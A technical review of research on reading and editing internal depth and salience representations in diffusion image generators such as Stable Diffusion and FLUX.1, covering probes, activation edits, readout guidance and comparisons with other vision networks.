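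Wang and Vastola worked out the mathematics for a simplified case in which the training pictures follow a Gaussian distribution. Every picture is then an average picture plus a sum of independent patterns of varying strength. Let s be the standard deviation of a pattern's strength across pictures, a the weight of the clean latent and b the weight of the noise. Rearranged, their solution gives the share of the pattern's final strength that the estimate already contains:

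share = a·s / √(a²s² + b²)

In natural images, coarse patterns such as a bright upper half vary most, so they have a large s. The weights of a 15-step run give these shares:

| Sampling step | Coarse pattern (s = 5) | Finer pattern (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 81% | 27% |
| 11 | 99% | 78% |

The coarse pattern grows much as the probes' accuracy does, quickly up to step 5 and little afterwards. One would expect this if the probes mostly read the coarse layout and that layout became visible in the estimate at about the same time. The values of s are only illustrative and real pictures are not Gaussian, but Wang and Vastola found that their solution describes the early phase of generation well in trained models, including Stable Diffusion.

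### What the estimate shows, and when

In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) measured how similar SDXL's estimate at each step looked to the finished picture. They found that the model needed about 30% of its steps to establish the overall structure, which would be between steps 4 and 5 in a run of 15. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) decoded estimates from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 in runs of 50 steps, and the objects in their examples are recognisable by step 16. If the steps were evenly spaced, step 16 corresponds to a noise timestep slightly below 700, compared with t = 714 for step 5 of 15.

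So the network's own estimate already shows the main contents of the picture at about the noise level where the probes' accuracy plateaus. For the hotel room at step 5, I expect a viewer could make out at least some of the layout in the estimate.

 The evidence for something earlier than the estimate is better at the very first steps.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, come closest to testing this. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They linked these features to object names, then used the active features to predict where each object in 5,000 new prompts would appear. Activations from the first of 50 steps gave a mean intersection over union of about 0.26, when the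 estimate still showed no visible clue to the final scene. Two regions of equal size reach 0.26 when they share 41% of their area, so the predicted positions were rough. Accuracy had mostly levelled off by the middle of the run.

This result concerns object positions, not depth. Tinaz and colleagues also judged the estimate by eye, and a blurred picture can contain information a person overlooks.

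Wang and Vastola, by contrast, report a rough outline in the estimate at the first step. Both observations can hold because the first estimate is close to an average picture. Wang and Vastola use a portrait as their example, and an average portrait has a face-like shape in the middle. Tinaz and colleagues use a prompt about several men walking on dirt with palm trees behind them, for which an average picture has no clear shape. An outline at step 1 may therefore come mostly from the prompt and reveal little about the particular picture being generated.

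For depth, the closest work to a direct comparison is *DAG* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2022), which predates the work of Chen and colleagues. *DAG* trains a small nonlinear network to read depth from diffusion models that generate bedrooms and churches and work on pixels instead of latents. It shows predicted images from several stages of sampling beside the depth maps read at the same stages, but it does not score a depth map computed from the predicted images. The network was trained only for t below 800 because Kim, Jang and colleagues found no useful depth information above that. In a 15-step run of Stable Diffusion, t is above 800 during the first three steps, but this is only a loose match because the models' noise schedules differ.

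Running MiDaS on the estimates would not settle the matter completely either. *Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well other models can judge such estimates, using ones decoded at step 8 of 40 from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer. A judge had to choose between two candidate images for the same prompt, one of which would end up correct and the other wrong. ImageReward, a model trained to score finished images, chose correctly for 52% of pairs when the prompt specified a number of objects and 57% when it specified their positions, compared with 50% for guessing. A multimodal model that answered specific questions about the objects chose correctly for 86% and 87%, so the estimates contained information that ImageReward could not use.

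MiDaS might fail on blurred estimates for the same reason, since it was trained on ordinary pictures. A good test would therefore include both MiDaS and a depth model trained on the estimates. Chen and colleagues published their code, so decoding the estimates for the same 371 test pictures would be a modest addition to their experiment. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

Newer models often predict a velocity, the direction from the clean latent towards the noise, but the clean latent can be estimated from it just as easily. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) derives this estimate for such models and uses it to detect unsafe content before a picture is finished, but warns that fine details may be unreliable at high noise. In models that edit an existing picture, *DiTailed* (2026) found the estimate fairly similar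 to the final result even at the highest noise level. This is weaker evidence about generation, because an editing model gets much of the layout from its input picture.

### Why an early readout is a prediction

When a probe reads a noised photograph, it only has to recover a layout that already exists. Moderate noise suits this task best. In *CleanDIFT* (2024), for example, a linear depth probe on Stable Diffusion 2.1 had its lowest error at t = 299. Early in generation, the final image does not exist yet, so the probe has to predict its layout.

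Such a prediction can fail even when the probe reads the activations correctly, because the layout may still change. Gandikota and Bau give an example with a prompt for a dog and a cat on a sofa. An intermediate estimate contains a cat's face, but the finished picture shows only a dog. A probe that detected the cat at that step would lose accuracy, since the label comes from the finished picture. The lower scores at steps 1 to 4 therefore reflect both layout that the probe cannot read and layout that later steps change.

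Chen and colleagues used a deterministic sampler, so the only randomness is in the starting noise. In Wang and Vastola's simplified case, the final strength of each pattern depends directly on how much of that pattern the starting noise contains. If a sampler adds fresh noise at each step, part of the outcome depends on that later noise, and no probe could predict that part in advance.

Fan and colleagues measured when such a sampler determines the outcome, using 10 sampling steps and 40 groups of six runs. The runs in a group were identical up to a chosen step, received different noise at that step, and shared all their random numbers afterwards. Changing the noise at one of the first two steps was far more likely to alter whether the finished image matched the prompt than changing it at steps 4 to 7. The first steps therefore decide most of the composition even with added noise, but the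 best possible performance of a probe at step 1 would be lower than with the sampler of Chen and colleagues.

Which steps count as early also depends on the total number of steps. With even spacing, the noise level of step 5 in a 15-step run occurs at step 15 of 50, or at about step 286 of 1,000. Chen and colleagues tested only 15-step runs, so their results cannot separate the effect of the noise level from the effect of the number of U-Net passes. Gandikota and Bau found that distilled versions of SDXL, which other researchers had retrained to generate a picture in a few steps, establish most of the structure in the first step.

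Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found a similar rise and plateau on newer models. They trained small nonlinear networks on activations from partway through generation to predict the finished image's scores from automatic scoring models. For Stable Diffusion 2, the rank correlation with the ImageReward score was 0.70 after 10% of the run and 0.99 after 20% and 30%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, another diffusion transformer, gave nearly the same figures. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a stable layout in the activations, which they also visualize. But a quality score is a single number that depends partly on the prompt, so predicting it early does not show when a depth map becomes readable.

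### Combining several noise levels

If different noise levels bring out different information, a readout that combines them should do better than one that uses a single level. Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht (2026) tested this in *MMDiff* on FLUX.1, keeping its 12 billion parameters frozen. They added noise to photographs at four levels (0.78, 0.52, 0.26 and 0.001, where 1 is pure noise) and collected activations from four layers at each level. A small transformer set the weight of each level at each position in the image, and a multi-layer decoder produced the map.

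On NYU Depth v2, a collection of indoor photographs with measured depth, combining the four levels cut the absolute relative error (AbsRel) from 0.431 to 0.118. Salience prediction improved much less, with the error per pixel on DUTS, a standard salient-object dataset, falling from 0.024 to 0.020. Akarken and colleagues conclude that perceptual information is spread over the whole denoising process.

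The depth result supports this less firmly than the size of the drop suggests. The single-level baseline used only the cleanest level, where the network has almost no noise left to remove. Given the *CleanDIFT* result, one moderately noisy level might have done nearly as well as all four, but Akarken and colleagues do not report that test. The amount of training data may also differ. The baseline's 0.431 reappears in an appendix experiment with 1,159 training photographs, whereas other depth experiments in the paper used up to 24,000.

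Large errors in a minority of the depth values also raised the average. With one noise level, 82% of the values were within 25% of the truth, so for the average error to reach 43%, the other 18% must have been off by more than 125% on average. With four levels, 95% were within 25%, so much of the gain came from removing large errors. Because the decoders are nonlinear, with about 36 million trainable parameters in total, they may compute part of the depth map themselves. *MMDiff* therefore shows that a frozen diffusion transformer contains a good deal of usable depth information, but not that a linear probe could read it at any one noise level.

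## Editing the internal depth and salience maps

A probe can accurately predict a picture's layout from the network's activations even if the network doesn't use that layout to make the picture. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues edited the activations during the first few steps until the probes predicted a different layout, then let the generation finish and checked whether the picture had the new layout.

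### How the edit works

For salience, the target is a shifted copy of the object's mask. Chen and colleagues randomly shifted each test picture's mask 90 to 120 pixels sideways and 90 to 120 pixels up or down. Each shift is about a fifth of the picture's width, or three to four positions on a 16×16 grid. They made five shifted masks for each of the 371 test pictures, which gave 1,855 edits.

They then generated each picture again from the same prompt and starting noise. Whenever a chosen self-attention layer had computed its activations, they paused the network and calculated

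g = ∂L(p(a), d′) / ∂a

Here a is the grid of activations, p is the probe for that layer and step, d′ is the shifted map, and L is the same loss as in the probe's training. Each entry of the gradient g measures how fast the loss would grow if the corresponding number in the activations grew. The edit keeps the weights the probe learned in training fixed and uses the Adam optimizer to adjust the activations gradually until the probe's prediction matches the shifted map.

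The network then continues with the edited activations instead of the original ones. The edit affects every later layer in that step, which changes the noise prediction and therefore the latent that enters the next step.

The depth edit follows the same procedure with different settings:

| | Salience edit | Depth edit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Shifted object mask | Shifted depth map, with the edge values filling the gap |
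| Loss | Cross-entropy | Huber |
| Self-attention layers | The 9 in the decoder half | All 16 |
| Sampling steps | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Layer edits per picture | 45 | 48 |

Chen and colleagues chose how many steps to edit in a preliminary study. Salience edits worked once they covered the first five steps, and depth edits once they covered the first three. Editing further steps added almost nothing. Late edits could not move the object effectively, which fits the finding that probe accuracy levels off after step 5.

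### The direction of the edit

A depth probe reads an activation along a single direction, and the gradient turns out to follow that direction exactly. At one position of the grid, the probe predicts w·a, where w is its list of weights and a is the activation. Its error is r = w·a − d′. If ℓ(r) is the loss for that error, the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂a = ℓ′(r) · w

The factor ℓ′(r) is a number, positive if the prediction is too high and negative if it is too low, so the gradient points along w or directly against it, whatever the activation is. This is still true after enlarging the map to 512×512 pixels. Each pixel's prediction is then a weighted average over nearby grid positions, so many pixels contribute to the gradient at one position, but every contribution is a multiple of w. The same holds for salience, with the difference between the "object" and "background" weights replacing w.

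Many different edits reach a given depth, because w·a = d′ is one equation with up to 1,280 unknowns. The shortest is

Δ = (d′ − w·a) / ‖w‖² · w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. To see why, split any edit into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the edit longer without changing the prediction, so the shortest edit has none.

In a two-dimensional example, the probe has weights w = (3, 1) and the activation is a = (0.1, 0.2), so the predicted depth is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The shortest edit that raises it to 1.5 is 1/10 · (3, 1) = (0.3, 0.1), which has a length of about 0.32. The edited activation is (0.4, 0.3), and the new prediction is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. Plain gradient descent moves the activation in the same direction and ends at the same point.

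Adam does not, because it divides the step for each coordinate by the typical size of that coordinate's recent gradients. In the example, the gradients for the first coordinate are always three times as large as those for the second. The division removes this difference, so both coordinates move by equal amounts and Adam reaches the target with the edit (0.25, 0.25), of length 0.35. This is the shortest edit plus (−0.05, 0.15), which is at right angles to w and so does not change the probe's output.

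For a single position with any number of weights, Adam's edit is

Δ = (d′ − w·a) / ‖w‖₁ · sign(w)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and sign(w) replaces each weight by +1 or −1. This ignores a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with 1,280 numbers per position the detour is larger than in the example. If the weights follow a bell curve, sign(w) lies at an angle of about 37 degrees to w, and 36% of the edit's squared length falls in directions that have no effect on the predicted depth. The edits therefore changed the activations in other ways besides their depth reading.

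The salience edit also has no natural stopping point. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probe becomes more confident, even where it already predicts the right class, so the size of the edit depends on how long Adam runs.

### Results for shifted maps

Chen and colleagues labelled the new pictures with TRACER and MiDaS and compared these labels with the shifted maps. As a baseline, they compared the shifted maps with the labels of the original pictures, which gives the score an edit would get if it left the picture unchanged.

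| | Measure | Edited pictures (median) | Unedited pictures (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Dice, higher is better | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Depth | RMSE, lower is better | 0.63 | 1.02 |

The text of the paper counts 1,855 edits for each property, while a figure caption gives 1,851 for salience.

Treating the object as a square lets us convert Dice scores into distances. If a square 326 pixels wide moves 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically, it overlaps its old position with a Dice of 0.46. A Dice of 0.69 means the same square is 55 pixels short of the target in each direction, about halfway there. The real objects may have moved further, because part of the mismatch is unrelated to position. The salience probes reached a Dice of only 0.84 against TRACER at step 5, so even a perfect edit would probably score no higher.

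If the depth maps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is again a guess, the squared RMSE between two maps equals 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. The edits would then have raised the correlation with the shifted map from 0.48 to 0.80.

### A second object and a moving motorbike

Shifting a whole depth map moves objects across the picture without changing their distances, so Chen and colleagues also changed the distance of one object. They copied the main object's part of the depth map, pasted it beside the original, and moved the copy farther away in several stages, shrinking it each time to match perspective. The edited pictures contained a second object in the matching place, which appeared more distant as they moved the copy back. In two of the examples it also became blurred.

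The blur is more interesting than the change in size because the edited map does not specify blur. In one example the distant object is also smaller, but the map already gave it a smaller outline, which may be enough to explain its size. Photographs often show distant objects out of focus, so the network may have treated the edit as a change in distance and not just as a new outline. However, each map required manual work, and Chen and colleagues showed only a few selected pictures and did not measure the effect over the whole test set.

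They also produced a sequence in which a motorbike moves through the frame. Every picture uses the same prompt, starting latent and random seed, and only the salience edit differs. This is also a single example, and it was not scored.

It is still uncertain whether distance changes smoothly with the size of an edit. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studied the effect of adding increasing multiples of a fixed vector in text-to-image models. For many attributes, the image kept its original state as the multiple grew, then jumped to the new one. A depth direction could behave the same way, and a few examples at different distances might not show the jump.

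### The evidence for a causal role

The comparison with unedited pictures shows that the edited activations influence where objects appear. If the edits had merely disturbed the generation, there would be no reason for the objects to end up closer to a target chosen at random.

It is less clear whether this influence depends on the direction the probe found. Each edit combines a direction in activation space with a spatial pattern that raises the activations in one region and lowers them in another. The pattern alone already outlines the object in its new place. Later layers might put an object there whichever direction is used, simply because the region differs from its surroundings.

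A random edit of equal size could test whether the object moves because the probe's depth or salience reading changes. It would keep the original edit's spatial pattern and its length at every position, but use a random direction. Among 1,280 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to w, so the random edit would typically change the probe's prediction by only 2 or 3% as much as the original. If the object still moved, the change in the reading would not be the cause. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test, which is the main gap in their causal argument.

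Later work on other kinds of network includes such controls. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) removes the depth direction from every activation of a vision transformer by subtracting the activation's component along that direction, then does the same with ten random directions. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) adds a probe's spatial axis to the activations of one object in a vision-language model, and also constructs control directions. Its outcome measure is weaker than that of Chen and colleagues, though, because it takes the object's new position from the probe itself rather than from the model's output.

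*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) distinguishes projecting out a probe's subspace, which tests whether a model's behaviour depends on that subspace, from adding a direction, which steers the output. The shifted maps show that a large enough change to the activations can alter the layout, but they don't show that the network would produce worse layouts without its depth direction.

Depth and salience are also hard to tell apart. Most of the test pictures have a prominent object that is nearer than its background, so pushing an activation towards "near" may also push it towards "object". If the object then moves, the MiDaS depth map shifts even if the edit worked through salience. Changing the distance of a wall or a stretch of road would test depth better than inserting a second object, because it would not create an object.

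Neither score measures what else changed in the picture. Dice compares the outline of the object with its target, so it would not fall if a dog became a different dog with the same outline, or if the background changed completely. Chen and colleagues aimed to preserve the original picture's content, but they give no figures for image quality or for how much of the content survived. They also used TRACER and MiDaS both to produce the labels for the probes and to score the edits, so the evaluation was not independent of the probes.

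Human judges would help with both problems. In ten experiments on FLUX.1, annotators for *DifFRACT* (2026) compared pictures made with and without an edit to the network's features. They did not know which picture was which, and answered one question about each pair by choosing from a fixed list of labels. In the five experiments with three annotators, Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.71 to 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

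### Moving objects with sparse autoencoder features

Tinaz and colleagues moved objects in the same version of Stable Diffusion without a probe or a target map. Each of their sparse autoencoders has 5,120 features, and each feature has its own vector in activation space. To confine a bee to the top left quarter of the picture, they took all the features linked to the word "bee" and changed the activations as follows:

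inside the quarter: a′ = a + β · Σf

everywhere else: a′ = a − Σf

Here Σf is the sum of those features' vectors, and β is the strength of the edit, which they scaled at each position by the size of the feature values there. They edited the bottleneck, where the grid has 8×8 positions, so a quarter of the picture covers 4×4.

They tried this with ten objects and all four quarters. A separate segmentation model, CLIPSeg, located the object in each finished picture, and an edit counted as a success if the object's centre fell in the intended quarter.

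| Part of the run | Strength β | Success |
|---|---|---|
| First 40% | 4,000 | 80% |
| Next 40% | 400 | 35% |
| Last 20% | 1,000 | 23% |
| Guessing | – | 25% |

The result agrees with Chen and colleagues that the layout can be changed early in the run but hardly at all later. In one example, an edit in the middle of the run was meant to move a large book to the top left. The book stayed where it was, and a tea cup in the top left quarter turned into a book. But style edits, such as a cartoon look, worked best at this stage, with a success rate of 93%.

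The early edits were ten times as strong as those in the middle, which weakens the comparison between stages. Tinaz and colleagues found that early edits needed a large β and suspect that there are two routes around the bottleneck. Skip connections carry information from the first half of the U-Net to the second, and classifier-free guidance adds a pass with an empty prompt. They do not report results at equal strength, so some of the drop from 80% to 35% could come from the weaker edit. Even so, the 23% in the last part of the run, at a strength of 1,000, suggests that timing matters a great deal.

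These edits concern the position of named objects, not distance. They still strengthen the case that Stable Diffusion's activations control layout, because the method finds its directions in a completely different way and the outcome is evaluated with a different model.

### Guiding the latent with a depth readout

Instead of overwriting activations, one can change the latent and leave the network to compute its activations as usual. At each sampling step, a small network reads depth from the activations and a loss measures what is wrong with it. The gradient of that loss passes back through the U-Net to the latent. In *Readout Guidance*, the gradient enters through the predicted noise:

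ε̂′ = ε̂ + s · ∇ D(r, f(zₜ))

Here f is the readout, r is the depth map the user wants, D is the distance between the two, and s sets the strength. The gradient ∇ is with respect to the latent zₜ. The sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so adding the gradient to that noise moves the latent in a direction that reduces D.

This edit is gentler than those of Chen and colleagues, because every activation still results from an actual latent, whereas their edits may create activations that no latent would produce. But this edit is a weaker test of whether the network uses its depth information. A gradient from an outside depth estimator, applied to the decoded picture, could steer the latent in much the same way, even if the network's own depth representation had no role in generation. Successful guidance mainly shows that the readout is accurate enough to be useful.

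Kim and colleagues were the first to guide generation with depth from the model's own activations. Their method, Depth-Aware Guidance, pushes each generated bedroom or church towards a plausible depth map rather than a particular one. The readout needed only 100 training images, with pseudo-labels from the depth estimator DPT. Training it on 1,000 images brought little improvement.

Without a target map, the loss has to come from somewhere else. Kim and colleagues use two sources:

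- One loss compares two readouts of the same picture. The better readout uses five blocks of the U-Net and the poorer one a single block, and the guidance changes the picture so that the poorer readout agrees with the better.
- The other loss comes from a small diffusion model that they trained on depth maps. They add noise to the predicted depth map and let this model remove it. The model does this badly if the map is unlike those in its training data, and the guidance reduces its error.

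To measure the effect, they ran DPT on 5,000 generated pictures and compared the resulting depth maps with those of real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how far apart two collections of images are in the features of a recognition network. Lower values mean the collections are more similar.

| Guidance | Bedrooms, FID of depth maps | Churches, FID of depth maps |
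|---|---|---|
| None | 15.71 | 17.69 |
| Agreement between readouts | 15.27 | 17.40 |
| Depth diffusion model | 14.18 | 17.43 |
| Both | 13.93 | 17.31 |

For bedrooms, most of the gain comes from the additional diffusion model, which adds outside knowledge about depth maps. The agreement loss, which uses only the network's own activations, has a small effect. The ordinary FID of the bedroom pictures worsened from 6.72 to 7.59. Kim and colleagues argue that this measure does not capture geometry, which is reasonable, but the guided pictures could also be less realistic in other respects. Using DPT for evaluation is questionable here because it also supplied the labels for the readout.

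Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They trained a new depth estimator on generated pictures and tested it on NYU Depth, which has measured depths. Its absolute relative error was 0.185 when trained on unguided pictures, 0.151 when trained on guided pictures, and 0.144 when trained on real data. So guidance made the generated pictures and their depth maps considerably more useful as training data.

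*Readout Guidance* lets the user specify the depth map. The readout for depth trains on photographs with MiDaS pseudo-labels, which takes 41 minutes on one graphics processor for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and under three hours for SDXL. The same design also reads human poses and edges. The paper shows depth guidance only in example pictures, where the readout separates foreground from background reliably but sometimes gives uneven depth within one object. It measures accuracy for poses alone, as the share of body joints that land close to their target:

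| Method on SDXL | Additional training images | Joints close to target |
|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 1.2% |
| Readout guidance | 100 | 15.2% |
| Readout guidance | 8,500 | 24.3% |
| T2I-Adapter | 3 million | 24.1% |
| T2I-Adapter with readout guidance | 3 million and 8,500 | 54.5% |

T2I-Adapter is an added network that takes the pose as an input. Guidance matched its accuracy with about 350 times fewer images, and combining the two worked much better than either alone. These results cannot be assumed to hold for depth, because a pose consists of a few points on a body, while a depth map covers the whole scene.

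When guidance is too strong, some pictures match the target pose but have cartoonish colours or surreal, textureless backgrounds. A sampler without added noise made such results more likely, so *Readout Guidance* recommends one that adds fresh noise at each step. It also divides the gradient by its own size, much as Adam does, because raw gradients sometimes produced excessive contrast and saturation. Guidance applies only to the first half of the run so that it doesn't interfere with fine detail later. With guidance, a picture takes about three times as long to generate, 33 seconds instead of 11 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

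### Depth guidance in diffusion transformers

In *ReaDiT Guidance*, Mahajan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1 and evaluated it on depth. They found that activations differ much less between the blocks of a diffusion transformer than between the layers of a U-Net, so their readout uses only one block from the middle of the network. The readout is a nonlinear network, with 53 million parameters in the Stable Diffusion 3 version, trained on about 16,000 photographs. At every sampling step, they use the gradient to adjust the latent several times.

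Mahajan and colleagues took target depth maps from generated images and real photographs, and compared them with an external estimator's depth maps of the guided images. They also trained ControlNet and OminiControl, two adapters that take a depth map as input, on the same photographs they used to train their readout.

| Method | Generator | RMSE, maps from generated pictures | RMSE, maps from photographs |
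|---|---|---|---|
| Readout Guidance, adapted | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.370 | 0.444 |
| ControlNet | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.262 | 0.302 |
| ReaDiT | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.249 | 0.337 |
| ControlNet with ReaDiT | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.260 | 0.296 |
| OminiControl | FLUX.1 | 0.097 | 0.129 |
| ReaDiT | FLUX.1 | 0.273 | 0.343 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, guidance does about as well as ControlNet, though ControlNet normally trains on far more data. On FLUX.1, OminiControl's error is less than half that of guidance, so an adapter that takes the target map as input is better for precise depth control. The results show that depth readouts can steer a diffusion transformer, which was uncertain after the work on U-Nets. The table has no row for unguided pictures, so it does not show how much of the match comes from the prompt. Generation with guidance takes about a minute per picture, twice as long as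 without it.

*StitchEdit* (2026) uses depth in a diffusion transformer to edit existing pictures. It first trains a low-rank adapter that makes the network output depth. It then uses gradients to find the layers where this ability is compatible with editing, and fine-tunes those layers. Because the method changes the network's weights, its success is only weak evidence that the original network used depth.

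### When the probe changes but the picture does not

An edit can produce the intended probe reading without changing the picture. Wang, Morano and colleagues (2026) call this probe hacking in *Linear Probes Can Guide*. They studied a generator that produces features of DINOv3, an image-recognition network, instead of an ordinary latent. A decoder then turns these features into a picture. Linear probes can read many properties from such features, including which parts of the picture are foreground, so this setup is close to the salience edit of 2023.

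The experiment specified a foreground shape and measured its overlap (intersection over union) with the foreground of the finished picture. The overlap was 27.4% without guidance towards the shape and 58.8% when the features were pushed along the probe's direction. The best method reached 76.8%. It shifts the noisy features along the probe's direction, runs the generator on them again, and uses the resulting change in the generator's clean estimate as the correction.

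The extra pass helps because features do not vary independently. A region that becomes foreground normally changes in texture, sharpness and many other ways, and a push along w alone leaves these as they were. The two-dimensional example can show the difference. Suppose that across many pictures the first number in the activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, and that the two are uncorrelated. With Σ for the table of variances and covariances, the least unusual edit that reaches the target is

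Δ = (d′ − w·a) / (wᵀΣw) · Σw

For w = (3, 1) this gives (3, 9)/18, or about (0.17, 0.50). The shortest edit, (0.3, 0.1), mainly changes the first number, which rarely changes much in real pictures. Both edits raise the prediction to 1.5, but later layers are more likely to respond normally to the (0.17, 0.50) edit, because it produces the kind of activation they often receive.

In one variant that Wang and colleagues tested, requests for foreground shapes and body-part positions scored 72 percentage points higher on the probe than in the finished picture, which had hardly changed. Chen and colleagues' edits clearly changed the pictures, so they did not completely fail in this way. But the edits did not correct for related features, which may be one reason the edited objects matched their targets with a score of only 0.69.

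## The same test on photographs and on other vision models

Chen and colleagues probed Stable Diffusion on pictures it was generating. Zhan and colleagues used photographs, with labels from depth sensors, 3D scans and human annotators. Any vision network can take a photograph as input, so they could also compare Stable Diffusion with networks that cannot generate pictures.

### Yes-or-no questions about two regions

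Each question concerns two marked regions, A and B, of the same photograph.

| Property | Question | Source of photographs | Input to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Is A farther away than B on average? | NYU Depth v2 | Signed difference |
| Support | Does B hold up A? | NYU Depth v2 | Signed difference |
| Same plane | Do A and B lie on the same plane? | ScanNet v2 | Absolute difference |
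| Perpendicular planes | Do A and B lie on perpendicular planes? | ScanNet v2 | Absolute difference |
| Shadow | Is one region the shadow of the other? | SOBA | Absolute difference |
| Occlusion | Are A and B parts of one object, split by something in front of it? | Separated COCO | Absolute difference |
| Material | Are A and B made of the same material? | DMS | Absolute difference |

For every property, Zhan and colleagues used 400 photographs for training, 100 for choosing settings and between 160 and 1,000 for testing. One photograph yields many pairs, so each classifier had between 7,152 and 19,238 training pairs, and the correct answer was yes for half of them.

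To describe a region, they compress the photograph to a latent, add noise at timestep t and run the U-Net once with an empty prompt. They repeat this for eight draws of noise and average the activations of one block. They then enlarge the grid of activations to the size of the photograph, average it over the pixels of the region and scale the result to length 1. Regions A and B now have one vector each, vA and vB. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the yes and no examples. It answers yes if

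w · v + b > 0

where v is the difference between the two vectors, and w and b are the weights and the constant from training.

For depth, v is vA − vB, so the weighted sum is w·vA − w·vB. The classifier in effect gives each region a depth score and subtracts one from the other, so it closely resembles the depth probe of Chen and colleagues. Swapping the regions reverses the sign, as it should, because only one of the two can be farther away.

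Whether two regions lie on the same plane doesn't depend on their order, so a signed difference would not work. Suppose one number in the activation encodes height above the floor. Two patches of floor, both at 0.1, differ by 0, while a patch of floor and a tabletop at 0.9 differ by 0.8 or −0.8, depending on which comes first. No single threshold separates 0 from both 0.8 and −0.8, but after taking absolute values, any threshold between 0 and 0.8 works. However, taking the absolute value is a nonlinear step. The five probes that use it measure how similar two regions are in certain respects, unlike the depth probe, which reads a property along one direction.

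The signed difference suits support less well than depth. In a scene with a sheet of paper on a table and a cushion on a chair, the classifier has to score the table lower than the chair to answer that the table holds up the paper and the chair doesn't. It has to do the opposite for the cushion, so it must get at least one of the four pairs wrong, however good the activations are. A high test score on support probably comes mostly from the types of object involved, since paper and cushions usually rest on something and tables usually have something on them.

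### Stable Diffusion beside DINOv2, OpenCLIP and VQGAN

Zhan and colleagues ran the same tests on several other networks. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without captions or labels. OpenCLIP learned to match images with their captions, using LAION, the web collection also used to train Stable Diffusion. VQGAN is an older image generator trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection. The table gives the ROC AUC on the test photographs as a percentage, where guessing scores 50.

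| Property | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Same plane | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Shadow | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Support | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Perpendicular planes | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Occlusion | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Material | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

Every network but VQGAN scores close to the ceiling on depth order, so the property separates them poorly. The pairs are also fairly easy, because Zhan and colleagues kept a pair only if one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. People find smaller differences hard to judge. Perpendicular planes separate the networks much better, with 24 points between the best and the worst. Stable Diffusion also has its largest lead over DINOv2 on this property.

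The comparison slightly favours Stable Diffusion, because Zhan and colleagues tuned its noise level for each property and averaged its activations over eight draws. They could have averaged the other networks' features over several crops of the photograph, but did not. Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean very little.

DINOv2 does about as well as Stable Diffusion, so a network can encode this much about a scene without learning to generate pictures. VQGAN, which generates pictures, came last on every property. It trained on ImageNet, a smaller dataset, but that doesn't fully explain its scores, because DINOv1 also trained on ImageNet and reached 91.4 on same plane and 97.1 on depth.

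Even the best networks score below 85 on material and occlusion. In the published examples of failure, the classifier misses that two pieces of fabric are the same material and that two visible parts of a sofa belong together. More training photographs might help with material, where Stable Diffusion scored 87.6 on the training pairs but 81.5 on the validation pairs. But 87.6 is low for pairs that the classifier had already seen. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the network represents material poorly or represents it in a form that this classifier can't use.

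### The best block and noise level for photographs

Zhan and colleagues tried eight U-Net blocks, and D3 was the best for all seven properties. Chen and colleagues also found their lowest depth errors at D3, the 16×16 block just after the bottleneck. The agreement is reassuring because a coarse grid affects the two studies' results very differently. Chen and colleagues scored a full map, in which blurred outlines count as errors, while Zhan and colleagues averaged over regions, which loses little when the grid is coarse.

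The best noise timestep varied more:

| Property | Best t (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Material | 20 |
| Depth | 60 |
| Support | 120 |
| Shadow and perpendicular planes | 160 |
| Occlusion | 180 |
| Same plane | 360 |

The noise has a weight of about 0.14 at t = 20 and is about as strong as the latent at t = 360. This order makes some sense, because a little noise hides fine detail such as weave and grain, while a wall or a floor is large enough to stay visible under much more.

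All these inputs are less noisy than those at the early sampling steps where depth is already readable during generation. Zhan and colleagues explain that a large timestep leaves too little information about the photograph. If noise hides the far end of a room, the network's prediction of what is there may differ from the real room, and the difference counts as an error. During generation, the network's prediction helps determine the finished picture, and the label comes from that picture.

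### A larger probe for depth and surface normals

El Banani and colleagues, in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, avoided linear probes because they doubted that 3D properties are encoded linearly, and also because a network may represent a property in several layers, so a linear probe on one layer could miss most of it. Their probe combines activations from several depths of the network through nonlinear convolutional layers, as the depth estimator DPT does. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, it uses activations from three blocks of the decoder half, with almost no noise in the input (t = 1) and an empty prompt.

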